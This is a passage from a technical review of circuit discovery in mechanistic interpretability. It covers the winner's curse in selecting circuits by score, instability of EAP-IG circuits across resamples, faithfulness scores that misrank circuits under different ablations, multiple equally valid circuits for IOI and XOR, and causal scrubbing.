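and the rest is luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the expected overstatement as

overstatement = (1 − h²) × √(s² + e²) × m(N)

For example, suppose a circuit's score is the percentage of prompts on which it gives the same answer as the model. The circuits average 80%, and their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 2 points. On 100 prompts, the chance error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, so h² is 4/(4 + 16) and a fifth of the winner's lead over the average is real. On 400 prompts, the chance error is 2 points and half of the lead is real.

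| Candidates | Prompts | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Overstatement |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 100 | 89.1% | 81.8% | 7.3 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 94.5% | 82.9% | 11.6 points |
| 30 | 400 | 85.8% | 82.9% | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 400 | 89.2% | 84.6% | 4.6 points |

Testing 30 candidates on 400 prompts takes 12,000 runs of the model, and testing 1,000 candidates on 100 prompts takes 100,000. Both searches find equally good circuits, but the score from the first is much closer to the true value. When scores are noisy, extra prompts often improve a search more than extra candidates do.

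The table assumes independent errors, which is pessimistic. The search usually scores all the candidates on the same prompts, so an easy set of prompts raises every score and doesn't affect the choice. Similar circuits also tend to make the same mistakes, so 1,000 near-copies behave like a much smaller pool.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test set. Circuit searches select candidates in the same way. In a pre-registered study, the final score on the test set exceeded accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points when the test set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Each run reused the same questions for many rounds, as circuit searches reuse their prompts.

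### How much circuit scores vary

For circuits, the best data on this variation come from Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They reran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts. Each one draws prompts at random from the original set and may draw the same prompt more than once, so it leaves out about a third of them. They then measured each circuit's error, the share of prompts on which its answer differs from the model's.

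Averaged over three models and three tasks, the error was 44%, with a standard deviation of about 5.4 points. With that spread, the best of 30 circuits would have an error about 11 points below the average. It is unclear how much of that advantage would remain on new prompts, because the spread includes both real differences between circuits and chance differences between prompt sets.

The circuits themselves changed too. Two circuits from different resamples shared on average 56% of their combined edges (the Jaccard index). For circuits of equal size, about 72% of each circuit's edges also appear in the other. When the researchers drew new datasets or paraphrased the prompts instead, the overlap rose to about 80%. This is odd because a bootstrap resample is supposed to imitate a new dataset. The repeated prompts in resamples may partly explain the difference.

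Some of the instability comes from the model. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of ablating an edge varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about half its mean. EAP's estimates of the same effects vary more, with a standard deviation that often exceeds the mean. A small change in the averages can move many borderline edges into or out of the circuit.

In their study of variance, Wu and colleagues reduced the part that comes from the estimate. Where EAP-IG uses one average gradient for the whole change in a signal, their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step:

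CEAP score = sum over steps of [gradient at the step × change in the signal during the step]

Suppose a signal rises by 0.9 while the gradient is 1, and by another 0.1 after the gradient has dropped to 0. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 1 by an average gradient of 0.5 and gives 0.5, but CEAP gives 0.9, which matches the actual effect. Wu and colleagues ran both methods on four samples of 1,000 prompts. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful.

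Another approach is to drop edges whose estimated effect is uncertain. An entry to last year's shared task for circuit methods, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), scores every edge on several bootstrap resamples and keeps those whose scores have a consistent sign. Its test uses the interval

mean ± 1.96 × (standard deviation across resamples) / √(number of resamples)

Dividing by the square root of the number of resamples makes this test too lenient. The standard deviation across bootstrap resamples already measures the uncertainty of the mean, so running more resamples should not shrink the interval. With 100 resamples, an edge can pass when its mean is only 0.2 standard deviations from zero, instead of the usual 2.

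Measuring the chance error in the score alone requires keeping the circuit fixed and changing only the test prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* does this by resampling the test set twice and comparing the two scores, which gives a noise floor for each task. Score differences between circuits mean very little if they are smaller than this floor. In one task about coloured boxes, the floor was about 122 percentage points because the fully ablated model did almost as well as the full model, which left the score's denominator close to zero. Wu and colleagues traced extreme scores on single prompts to the same cause.

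### When the top score does find a better circuit

An inflated score is not a reason to reject the circuit. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper about randomised experiments, separates the error in the winner's estimated value from the loss caused by not choosing the truly best option. If all the candidates are equally good, the winner's score is too high, but no other candidate would have been a better choice.

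*Query Circuits* offers some evidence that choosing by score can work. Its search explains a model's answer to a single prompt. It writes nine paraphrases of the prompt, uses EAP-IG to find a circuit for each of the ten versions, and keeps the one that scores highest on the original. The score is

NDF = 1 − |model's result − circuit's result| / |model's result − result on the contrast prompt|

with negative values counted as 0. On multiple-choice exam questions, the selected circuits had 1.3% of the edges of a small Llama model and reached an average NDF of 0.6. A circuit found from the original prompt alone needed about 52% of the edges to reach that level. Adding paraphrases can only raise the result, because the search keeps the maximum, and here there are no new prompts to test on because the circuit is supposed to explain just one.

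The researchers therefore tried a different test. They took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly favoured the stereotypical gender, and looked for gender-related features in the best and worst of each prompt's ten circuits. Switching off the features from the best circuit reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the worst. This supports using the score to tell good circuits from bad ones. It is weaker evidence that the score can separate circuits with similar scores, a choice that is more common at the end of a search. The researchers had also kept only prompts whose best circuit scored above 0.8. The practical effect was small, with the average probability gap falling by 0.06 from 0.54.

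More prompts reduce chance error but not systematic error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the promised benefit is entirely illusory, even though the model predicts past outcomes accurately and the winner is evaluated on separate data. The chosen option lies in a region where the model had little data and its predictions happen to be wrong. Circuit selection could fail similarly if some circuits are simply more robust to ablation.

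### When the score prefers the worse circuit

In October 2026, Geng and colleagues published the most thorough test of this possibility. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size and checked whether the one with the higher faithfulness score also reproduced the model's behaviour better.

The test used fourteen tasks in two suites. The Human suite contains four tasks for which people had published circuits: IOI (963 edges), predicting a later year (235 edges), completing Python documentation (24 edges) and predicting the letters of an acronym (8 attention heads). The other suite contains ten InterpBench models, whose known circuits have 72 to 587 edges in the form used for the test.

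Each circuit gets two measurements on separate sets of 100 prompts. The faithfulness score, F, is the negative KL divergence from the full model on the validation prompts, so higher is better. F is calculated separately under resample, mean and zero ablation. Held-out behaviour, Q, is the percentage of test prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, even when that answer is wrong. For the later-year task, Q instead counts any year after the starting one as correct. Q always uses resample ablation, with replacement values from three other prompts for each test prompt.

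If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W the one with the lower Q, the score misranks the pair when

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues edited known circuits without running a search. They removed some of each circuit's components and added the same number from outside it. They swapped from one component up to 75% of the circuit, with about 30 random versions at each swap size. Under resample ablation, the faithfulness score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits on the Human tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% on InterpBench.

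F sometimes failed badly under zero ablation. For the later-year task, the researchers made 30 circuits by replacing half of the published circuit's edges. These altered circuits were right on 56% of prompts on average, compared with 99.7% for the published circuit, yet F ranked the altered circuit higher in 26 of the 30 comparisons.

The second experiment used real searches with EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, a version of subnetwork probing with a mask for every edge. Each method ran 30 times per task on different samples of 100 prompts and had to return a circuit of exactly the published size, which gave 1,680 circuits in total. The two circuits in each pair came from the same method and task, so comparing them is close to the choice someone faces after running one method with several seeds.

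On the Human tasks under resample ablation, the worse circuit scored better in 13.2% of pairs for Edge-SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. The table gives the pooled results.

| Ablation used for the score | Misranked pairs | Misranked, leaving out ties in Q | Mean loss in Q | Median loss in Q | Losses of 5 points or more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Resample | 18.0% | 21.3% | 1.4 points | 0.7 points | 36 of 959 |
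| Mean | 27.6% | 32.6% | 2.3 points | 1.0 point | 136 of 1,467 |
| Zero | 41.2% | 48.8% | 5.6 points | 1.7 points | 506 of 2,192 |

The second column is the rate that Geng and colleagues report. It includes pairs with equal Q, which by definition cannot be misranked. The third column excludes these 822 of the 5,316 pairs. By this measure, choosing a circuit by its score under zero ablation was hardly better than choosing at random.

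The rates were lower on InterpBench, at 8.7%, 12.0% and 28.9%, and the losses were smaller. Geng and colleagues don't attribute this to the artificial models alone, because the tasks and candidates also differ.

The choice of ablation can reverse the result. In comparisons of the published IOI circuit with each of ACDC's 30 circuits, the worse circuit never scored higher under resample ablation but always did under mean ablation. ACDC's circuits matched 94.7% of the model's answers on average, and the published circuit matched 99.0%.

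### Agreement between metrics

Checking the choice with another formula does not always catch a misranking. Geng and colleagues repeated the comparisons with the logit difference and the probability difference. Under resample ablation, these misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of the Human pairs, about the same as the KL score. Across all three ablations, all three metrics ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 Human comparisons, and in 144 of these it was worse by at least 5 points. On InterpBench the corresponding numbers were 3,019 and 150.

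In their counts, all three metrics agreed on which circuit was better in 5,220 Human comparisons, and they were wrong in 21% of those. The KL score alone was wrong in 34% of comparisons without a tie in Q. Agreement therefore helps, but less than it would if the metrics were independent. All three are computed from the same runs of the model, so an ablation that favours a circuit is likely to improve all of its scores.

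### How far to trust Q

These results depend on Q being a good measure of quality, and some evidence supports this. The known InterpBench circuits reach a Q of 97% to 100%, and Q generally falls as more of a known circuit is replaced. On IOI, Q drops from 99% for the published circuit to 48% when 75% of it is replaced. Q works less well for Python documentation, where the published circuit matches only 34% of the model's answers.

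Many of the measured losses are also too small to rely on. On most Human tasks, Q comes from 300 answers (100 prompts with three sets of replacement values), so the median loss of 0.67 points under resample ablation is two answers. If two circuits give different answers on 4% of prompts, the chance error in the difference between their Q values can be as large as 2 points. Some of the small misrankings may therefore be errors in Q rather than in the score.

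Q and the KL score also reward different things. Suppose the model gives the right name a probability of 90% on every prompt and the wrong name 10%. Circuit B gives the right name 51% every time. Circuit W gives it 90% on 95 of 100 prompts but only 40% on the other five. B counts as better because its Q is 100% and W's is 95%, but W has the lower average KL divergence, at 0.03 against 0.35 for B. Someone who wants to explain the model's confidence would reasonably choose W, and for that purpose ranking W above B would not be a mistake.

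Q always uses resample ablation, so if a score uses mean or zero ablation, a high misranking rate shows that its ablation and resample ablation favour different circuits. This is evidence against the score only if resample ablation suits the question.

Nor does a high Q prove that a circuit is the mechanism, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge.

### Context distortion and the restoration test

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to context distortion, the change that ablation makes to a circuit's inputs. A component that depends on a signal from outside the circuit may fail in the test although it works in the full model, while a less important component that doesn't need the signal is unaffected. A circuit that keeps the less important component can then score higher than one that keeps the more important one.

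To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the search results and gave the circuits back some of the original signals:

1. Run the full model on the prompt and save its signals.
2. Group the edges outside the circuits by the component that receives them.
3. Choose 80% of the groups at random and restore their original signals, leaving all other replacements as they were.
4. Check whether the KL score now prefers the circuit with the higher original Q.
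5. Try ten random choices, then repeat the procedure with 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the groups. After a success, draw the smaller choices from the groups that worked.
6. Test every successful choice on the held-out prompts.

In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one choice corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. Restoring 5% of the groups, typically one receiving component and 17 edges, was enough in 60 cases. The method worked in 49 of the 50 cases that used resample ablation, so taking replacement values from real prompts does not prevent the problem. A signal that is normal for the prompt it came from can still disrupt a circuit that is processing a different one.

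This is good evidence that the score's preference depends on the replaced signals, and sometimes on very few of them. But the 96% figure is less impressive than it looks, because each case allowed up to 50 attempts. At the 80% level, 92 cases had at least one success in ten attempts, which is what we would expect if each attempt had an independent 22% chance of success. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls, so the test doesn't show whether other changes to the same number of signals would reverse the ranking as often. It would also help to know how often restoring signals makes a correct ranking wrong.

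The researchers selected only cases with a loss in Q of at least 0.5 points and a misranking on both sets of prompts, and the average loss was 3.4 points. The 96% therefore applies to persistent failures with larger losses than usual, and may not hold for the many small ones. Restoration is also not a better way to score circuits, because the restored signals may carry information that the circuit should have computed itself.

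### Choosing between close candidates

When several circuits have similar scores, the first step is to check whether the difference exceeds the noise. The finalists should all run on the same new prompts, because the comparison then depends only on the prompts where they differ. Suppose two circuits match the model on 93% and 92% of 200 prompts, and on 20 of those prompts exactly one of them matches. The standard error of the difference is √(0.1/200), or 2.2 points, so the 1-point lead is within the noise. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 4,000 prompts, which is practical for tasks like IOI, where a template generates the prompts. For a KL score, the standard error can be calculated from the per-prompt differences.

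Researchers should report the winner's score on prompts used in neither the search nor the selection, along with the number of candidates compared. The software *CircuitKIT* (Seth et al., 2026) by default uses 256 examples for the search and another 256 for the evaluation. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions removed the average bias from a reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. If there are no prompts to spare, the method in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) can calculate a valid confidence interval for the winner from the original data. It works even when the candidates' errors are related, as they usually are for circuits, and can also give intervals for near-winners.

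Fresh prompts make the reported score more accurate but don't necessarily lead to a better choice. In Hu and Tang's experiments, stricter rules for accepting a change did no better over whole runs than simply keeping the best scorer. For circuits, new prompts with the same ablation also leave context distortion unchanged. The finalists therefore need to be compared under a second ablation that suits the question, and checked for how often their answers match the model's. If one circuit leads on KL and another on matching answers, the choice depends on whether the explanation is meant to cover the model's confidence or only its answers.

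The search is also worth rerunning on resampled prompts to see whether it returns much the same circuit. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, though their own EAP-IG circuits missed this threshold on average. CircuitKIT uses only three resamples, which takes less compute but gives a rough estimate. If the finalists remain tied after these checks, all of them belong in the results, even if one has a small lead in the original score.

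## When several different circuits all pass

If two runs of a search return circuits with the same score but few edges in common, the model may contain two mechanisms, the circuits may be two versions of one mechanism, or the test may be so easy that many unrelated circuits pass it. Until someone finds out which is true, each circuit is known only to be one way of passing the test.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

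Nobody can check every circuit in GPT-2, but this is possible in a tiny network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks with two small hidden layers to compute logic gates and then counted the explanations that fitted. Their main example is XOR, which can be built from simpler gates in more than one way:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

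An explanation has to state which of these the network computes, and in which neurons.

The researchers tried both of the usual ways of finding an explanation. In the circuit-first approach, they ran each subset of the network on its own and kept those that got every answer right. They then looked for readings of each circuit, which assign every neuron a gate that fits its activations. In the algorithm-first approach, they started from a candidate algorithm and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They tested each match by swapping a value between two inputs, in both the algorithm and the network, and checking whether the outputs still agreed. The share of swaps after which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and they accepted only matches with an IIA of 100%.

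In a network with three neurons in each hidden layer, the explanation was not unique in any of four respects:

- 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly.
- Each circuit had 536 valid readings on average, or 45,543 in total.
- Both of the algorithms they tried matched the network perfectly.
- The same algorithm fitted in many places, with 159 matches for the two algorithms together.

There are so many readings partly because a neuron's activations can be split into true and false at different points. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 0.9 when both are. With a cut-off of 0.3 it is an OR gate, and with 0.7 an AND gate.

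As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. Training a network on several gates at once lowered the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

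These counts exaggerate the number of real alternatives. The circuit search doesn't require minimality, so it counts a working circuit and the same circuit with a harmless extra connection as two. But two incompatible explanations are enough to show that the criteria don't single one out, and both XOR algorithms passed. Méloux and colleagues add that preferring the sparsest circuit didn't single one out either.

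Testing on more inputs, or comparing exact outputs instead of true or false, would rule out some candidates. However, the network's own output may be arbitrary on inputs far from its training data, so a circuit that differs from it there is not clearly worse. Two circuits can also give the same output on every input while taking different steps, and only tests of their internal steps can tell them apart.

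### Searching for a second circuit on purpose

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 small by changing the search so that it avoids circuits it has already found. Once a search has returned a circuit R, the next one adds a fourth term to the DiscoGP objective:

L = fidelity + λₛ × sparsity + λ꜀ × completeness + λₒ × overlap

sparsity = (1/|E|) × (sum of σ(l(e)) over all edges)

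overlap = (1/|E|) × (sum of σ(l(e)) over the edges in R)

where |E| is the number of edges in the model and σ(l(e)), the sigmoid of an adjustable number l(e), is roughly the probability of keeping edge e. Keeping a new edge costs λₛ, while keeping one from R costs λₛ + λₒ, so the search reuses an edge only if it is worth the higher price.

On IOI this produced the 1,158-edge circuit described earlier (A) and a second one with 1,289 edges (B), which is also 100% accurate and just as complete. They share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 distinct edges in the two circuits. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce, although Chen and colleagues call it close to chance. On eight other tasks, mostly tests of grammar, the pairs overlapped by 5% to 11% and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

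Two ordinary DiscoGP runs with different random seeds share 18.5% of their edges on IOI and up to 26% on the other tasks. Rerunning a search without the penalty therefore understates how different two passing circuits can be.

A and B differ much less in their components than in their edges. Of the components in either circuit, 64% are in both, compared with about 54% expected by chance for circuits that each use around 70% of all components.

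Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times with the penalty. The circuits had 929 edges on average and were 99.6% accurate. Together they used 7,382 different edges, of which only 11 appeared in all 20 circuits. Without the penalty, the circuits used 6,560 different edges, of which 20 appeared in every circuit. The researchers conclude that the searches don't converge on a common core.

The circuits overlap more than chance would predict. Twenty random circuits of this size would cover about 14,300 edges, nearly twice as many as the real ones, and would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them. Although the searches disagree about most edges, the 11 edges that all the real circuits share are enough to get more than 90% of the answers right.

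### Matching the answer or the whole output

Agreement between two runs also depends on what the search has to reproduce. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with its usual KL loss and with a task loss that rewards only the right answer.

| Behaviour | Loss | Average edges | Accuracy | Lowest overlap between two runs | Edges in every run, out of those in any run |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IOI | Task | 320 | 98.7% | 6.4% | 35 of 644 |
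| IOI | KL | 499 | 97.0% | 34.0% | 226 of 787 |
| Python documentation | Task | 1,749 | 99.8% | 10.9% | 329 of 3,241 |
| Python documentation | KL | 3,428 | 88.3% | 34.4% | 1,570 of 5,512 |

Chen and colleagues think the KL loss makes the method look more stable than it is, because it also keeps edges that matter for the rest of the output but not for the task. They may be right, but the task loss, like the one Gao and colleagues used for pruning, doesn't penalise a circuit that works differently from the model. Someone who wants to explain the model should therefore give more weight to the agreement under KL, although even there two runs can differ in about two thirds of their combined edges.

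Much of the evidence from Chen and colleagues also comes from zero ablation on GPT-2 small. Circuits found this way may keep some edges only to make up for missing average signals. Many different edges could do that, so two circuits could share a mechanism and differ only in these extra edges. The results for ACDC fit this explanation. With contrast prompts, its circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in every run. With zero ablation, they averaged 2,195 edges, but only 302 appeared in every run.

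Zero ablation can't be the whole explanation, because the Edge Pruning runs used contrast prompts and still produced circuits that overlapped by as little as 6% under the task loss. The choice of model may matter less, since the 20-run result also held for the similarly sized Pythia-160M, although its IOI circuits were only about 80% accurate.

### The three-edge circuit

Starting from the 11 shared edges, Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest set that still does the task. They found a single path of three edges:

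input → MLP 0 → head 10.7 (value input) → output

Layers and heads are numbered from 0, so head 10.7 is in the eleventh layer. With everything else set to zero, this path gives the right name 86.7% of the time.

The circuit probably doesn't work the way the model does. In their manual study of IOI, Wang and colleagues listed head 10.7 among the heads that lower the score of the name they attend to. The path contains no query or key edges to steer the head's attention, so the head should attend equally to every word. It would then lower the score of "John" more than that of "Mary", because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once. That would leave "Mary" with the higher score. In the full model, the same head attends mostly to "Mary" and so lowers the score of the right answer. If this reading is correct, the circuit gets its answers from a side effect of the ablation.

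Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the full model:

| Edges removed | IOI accuracy |
|---|---:|
| None | 100.0% |
| Input → MLP 0 | 99.9% |
| MLP 0 → head 10.7 | 99.9% |
| Head 10.7 → output | 99.8% |
| MLP 0 → head 10.7 and head 10.7 → output | 31.6% |
| Input → MLP 0 and head 10.7 → output | 31.4% |
| Input → MLP 0 and MLP 0 → head 10.7 | 31.3% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude that no single edge is indispensable, and the single removals show this. The results for pairs are harder to explain. The edges lie in sequence, so cutting one already breaks the path, and cutting a second should do little more damage unless it also affects other routes. The 31% accuracy is also well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model usually picks the wrong name.

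The table also shows that the completeness test is easy to pass here. Removing three edges is enough to ruin the model's performance, so a circuit that contains those three is likely to pass regardless of what its other 900 edges do.

When Chen and colleagues barred DiscoGP from using any of the three edges, it found no IOI circuit with an accuracy above 80%. It succeeded again after they split the prompts by whether the right answer is the first or the second name. They take this as evidence that even the set of three edges isn't essential. But within each half, a circuit can succeed by always copying the name in the same position, without detecting which name is repeated. This is easier than IOI, so the three edges may still be essential for the full task.

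### Why many circuits should exist

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect rival circuits. Suppose that each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's output on each prompt. A circuit's effect is then the sum over its edges. As with the omitted components that cancel, so many subsets share a limited range of totals that some must nearly coincide. The proof runs as follows:

1. Write down each edge's effect on every output in the test, and let B be the largest effect. For a circuit of n edges, every total lies between −nB and nB.
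2. Divide this range into steps of width δ. If the test measures D outputs, the number of possible combinations of steps, or cells, is at most (⌈2nB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ.
3. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits fall into the same cell, so their outputs differ by at most δ.
4. If a cell contains more circuits than could overlap heavily with any one of them, it must contain two that overlap little.
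5. If the model prefers its answer by a margin of γ, and a circuit shifts every output by less than γ/2, the circuit gives the same answer as the model.

The proof leaves out layer norm and assumes that the edges' effects add up. The second simplification is doubtful for a circuit that removes 97% of the edges, since components then receive very different inputs. The proof also assumes that the circuits' outputs stay close to the full model's. This assumption matters most because the counting shows only that two circuits resemble each other, and both could be equally bad at reproducing the model.

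The guarantee also weakens as the test grows. GPT-2 small has about 2^6,436 possible circuits of 1,000 edges. If the test measures one logit difference per prompt and B equals δ, each prompt multiplies the number of cells by about 2,000. After roughly 590 prompts there are more cells than circuits, so the proof no longer guarantees similar pairs, though they may still exist. The searches are therefore stronger evidence of rival circuits than the theorem is.

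### Mappings that do the computing

The algorithm-first approach has a related weakness. To match an algorithm to a large network, researchers need a mapping from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. DAS looks only for directions, so its mappings are linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

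- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different internal states, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some state that produces it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Every input has its own internal state, so the mapping can in effect identify the input from that state and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, it can select a state that makes the network produce the required output. Because the mapping is then doing the computing, we learn nothing about the network from a perfect match.

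This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as the mapping for Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm for IOI has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. The algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly, even though those models can't do the task and so violate the proof's fifth assumption.

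Restricting the mapping to linear functions makes the match reflect what the model can do again. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear match improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy during training and came close to perfect only at the end. But a linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that the mapping had learned part of the task. The restriction also makes sense only if the model stores the information linearly, an assumption Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify.

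Testing on names that had not been used to fit the mapping also helped. The flexible mapping scored poorly on them, as it would if it had memorised its examples.

A search that only switches edges on and off has far less freedom than these mappings. It gains some of that freedom if it also fits constants, rescales the output or retrains weights, which makes a high score weaker evidence for the circuit it finds.

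### Different edges, same computation

Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which appeared a month after the paper by Chen and colleagues and shares an author with it, argues this for the task of copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The researchers tested five conditions: words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and a mixture. In each of five Pythia models, they used ACDC with contrast prompts to find three circuits per condition, 75 in total.

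In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from the same frequency band shared 39% of their combined edges on average, compared with 37% for two circuits from different bands. The band therefore has some effect on which edges ACDC selects, but rerunning the search on new words from the same band changes the circuit almost as much as switching to a different band.

To test whether the differences matter, the researchers started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added those found for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others, so the edges that seemed specialised were almost equally useful on every band. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band.

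Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in the four larger models. The edges common to all five recovered much less, only 14% of the full accuracy in the largest model. A very small intersection, like the 11 edges from Chen and colleagues' 20 runs, may therefore reflect how strict the criterion is. Counting edges that appear in most runs better shows what the circuits share.

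The researchers also inserted the model's internal state from one prompt into another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because the swaps worked best in late layers, where the state may already contain the answer.

A control experiment shows that the method can detect real differences. The researchers trained small transformers on two rules, copying a word from the prompt and looking up an answer in a memorised table, with a cue at the start of each prompt showing which applied. In six models, direct ablations had confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and lookup on MLP layers. ACDC's circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges, compared with 21% for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on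 the other.

This makes the result for frequency bands more convincing, but it doesn't settle the dispute about IOI. There was little reason to expect a separate copying mechanism for rare words. Circuits A and B from Chen and colleagues also both give the right name on every prompt, so testing each on the other's prompts wouldn't show whether they work differently.

### Telling two mechanisms from one

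Both papers agree that a single search doesn't identify a unique set of edges. Chen and colleagues treat a second set as another mechanism that the model could be using, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats it as another version of the same computation.

The completeness results are evidence against A and B being independent mechanisms. Removing A lowers accuracy to 46%, even though it leaves in place the 1,193 edges of B that A lacks. If B were a separate route to the answer, the model should still be able to use it. B must therefore depend on some of the 96 edges it shares with A, or the other remaining edges must interfere with it.

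A more direct test would keep the 96 shared edges and remove the rest of A, the rest of B, or both. If the model uses two routes, it should perform well without either one but much worse without both. If the shared edges implement the mechanism and the others contribute little, removing both sets of unshared edges should do little harm. Little harm could also mean that the model normally uses edges outside both circuits, so it would help to check whether the shared edges work alone.

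Two routes could still carry out the same steps. Prompts on which the candidate rules disagree can again test this. For example, "copy the first name" and "suppress the repeated name" give different answers on half of the IOI prompts. Where circuits A and B disagree, the full model's answer shows which circuit, if either, follows the model's rule. If they never disagree, one can swap signals between them at the components they share. A signal that represents the repeated name in both circuits should still work after the swap.

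Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a test for whether two models use the same algorithm, even when that algorithm is unknown. The test alters parts of each model that don't affect the behaviour, then checks whether the altered versions' internal states are more like those of their own model than those of the other. If they aren't, the score is close to 1. On IOI, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other, but 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. In principle the test could compare two circuits in one model. But it relies on a known circuit to decide which parts are safe to alter, so an error in that circuit could affect the result.

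### When any of the circuits will do

For some purposes it doesn't matter that several circuits pass. Méloux and colleagues point out that explanations can be judged by whether they help to predict and control a system. They also note that physics has two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make identical predictions. On this view, a circuit that correctly predicts the model's behaviour on new prompts is useful even if another does so equally well.

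Control is a more demanding standard. Someone who removes a circuit to stop a harmful behaviour needs to know whether another route can take over. Someone who edits a single edge needs to know that the model uses it, and a circuit's score can't establish that if an equally good circuit leaves the edge out. The two circuits then predict different effects from cutting that edge in the full model, so cutting it will test them, provided that backup components don't hide the effect.

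It is therefore worth recording how often each edge appears across repeated searches before attributing a behaviour to particular edges. If the method allows it, at least one of those searches would ideally penalise overlap with circuits already found. If the edges found in most runs can do the task by themselves, they are the best candidates for a mechanism. But if a penalised search finds a circuit that does equally well without those edges, the results support only the claim that each circuit is sufficient under the ablation used.

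## Testing a circuit with random and adversarial ablations

The usual faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit at once, so a search only has to find a circuit that produces the right output in that one state. A stricter test ablates the model in many ways that should all be harmless if the explanation is right. The ablations can be random, or an optimiser can look for the most damaging one.

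### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a test that makes random replacements inside the circuit as well as outside it. The researcher writes down what each part of the circuit is supposed to compute. The test then replaces that part's signal with its value on another input for which the computation should give the same result. Parts outside the circuit can take their values from any input.

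Suppose a model reads three numbers and decides whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. According to the explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results. Part C and the third number don't matter. For the input (5, 6, 7), where the answer is yes, the test works back from the output:

1. Choose a random input for which D should also give "yes", such as (8, 0, 4).
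2. On that input A should give "yes" and B "no". Choose a new input for each that keeps its result the same, such as (9, 1, 2) for A and (6, 2, 5) for B.
3. A should need only the first number, so keep the 9 and take the other two from a random input. A might then run on (9, 4, 10). In the same way, B keeps its 2 and might run on (7, 2, 0).
4. Run C on a random input.
5. Pass the three signals to D and check whether it still gives "yes".

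If A really checks whether the first number is greater than the third, it gives "no" on (9, 4, 10). B also gives "no", so D gets the wrong answer and the mistake shows up. Ablating only the parts outside the circuit would not reveal the mistake, because A would still run on its normal input.

The program repeats this for many inputs and compares the average loss with the intact model's. For a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced, Redwood Research set the intact model's loss at 100% and the loss with shuffled labels at 0%. Two explanations that each left out some detail scored 88% and 84%. The full explanation scored 72%, with up to 51 different inputs combined in a single run. More specific explanations tend to score lower because they allow more replacements.

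A simple account of induction in a two-layer model scored 35% under causal scrubbing. The researchers then let the relevant head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, added some pathways from the first layer and treated three first-layer heads separately, which raised the score to 86%. The revised account may well be better, but the researchers were also searching by hand for a higher score. An explanation that allows no replacements would score 100%, so researchers need to report how specific an explanation is alongside its causal scrubbing score, just as they need to report a circuit's size alongside its faithfulness score.

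### What causal scrubbing can miss

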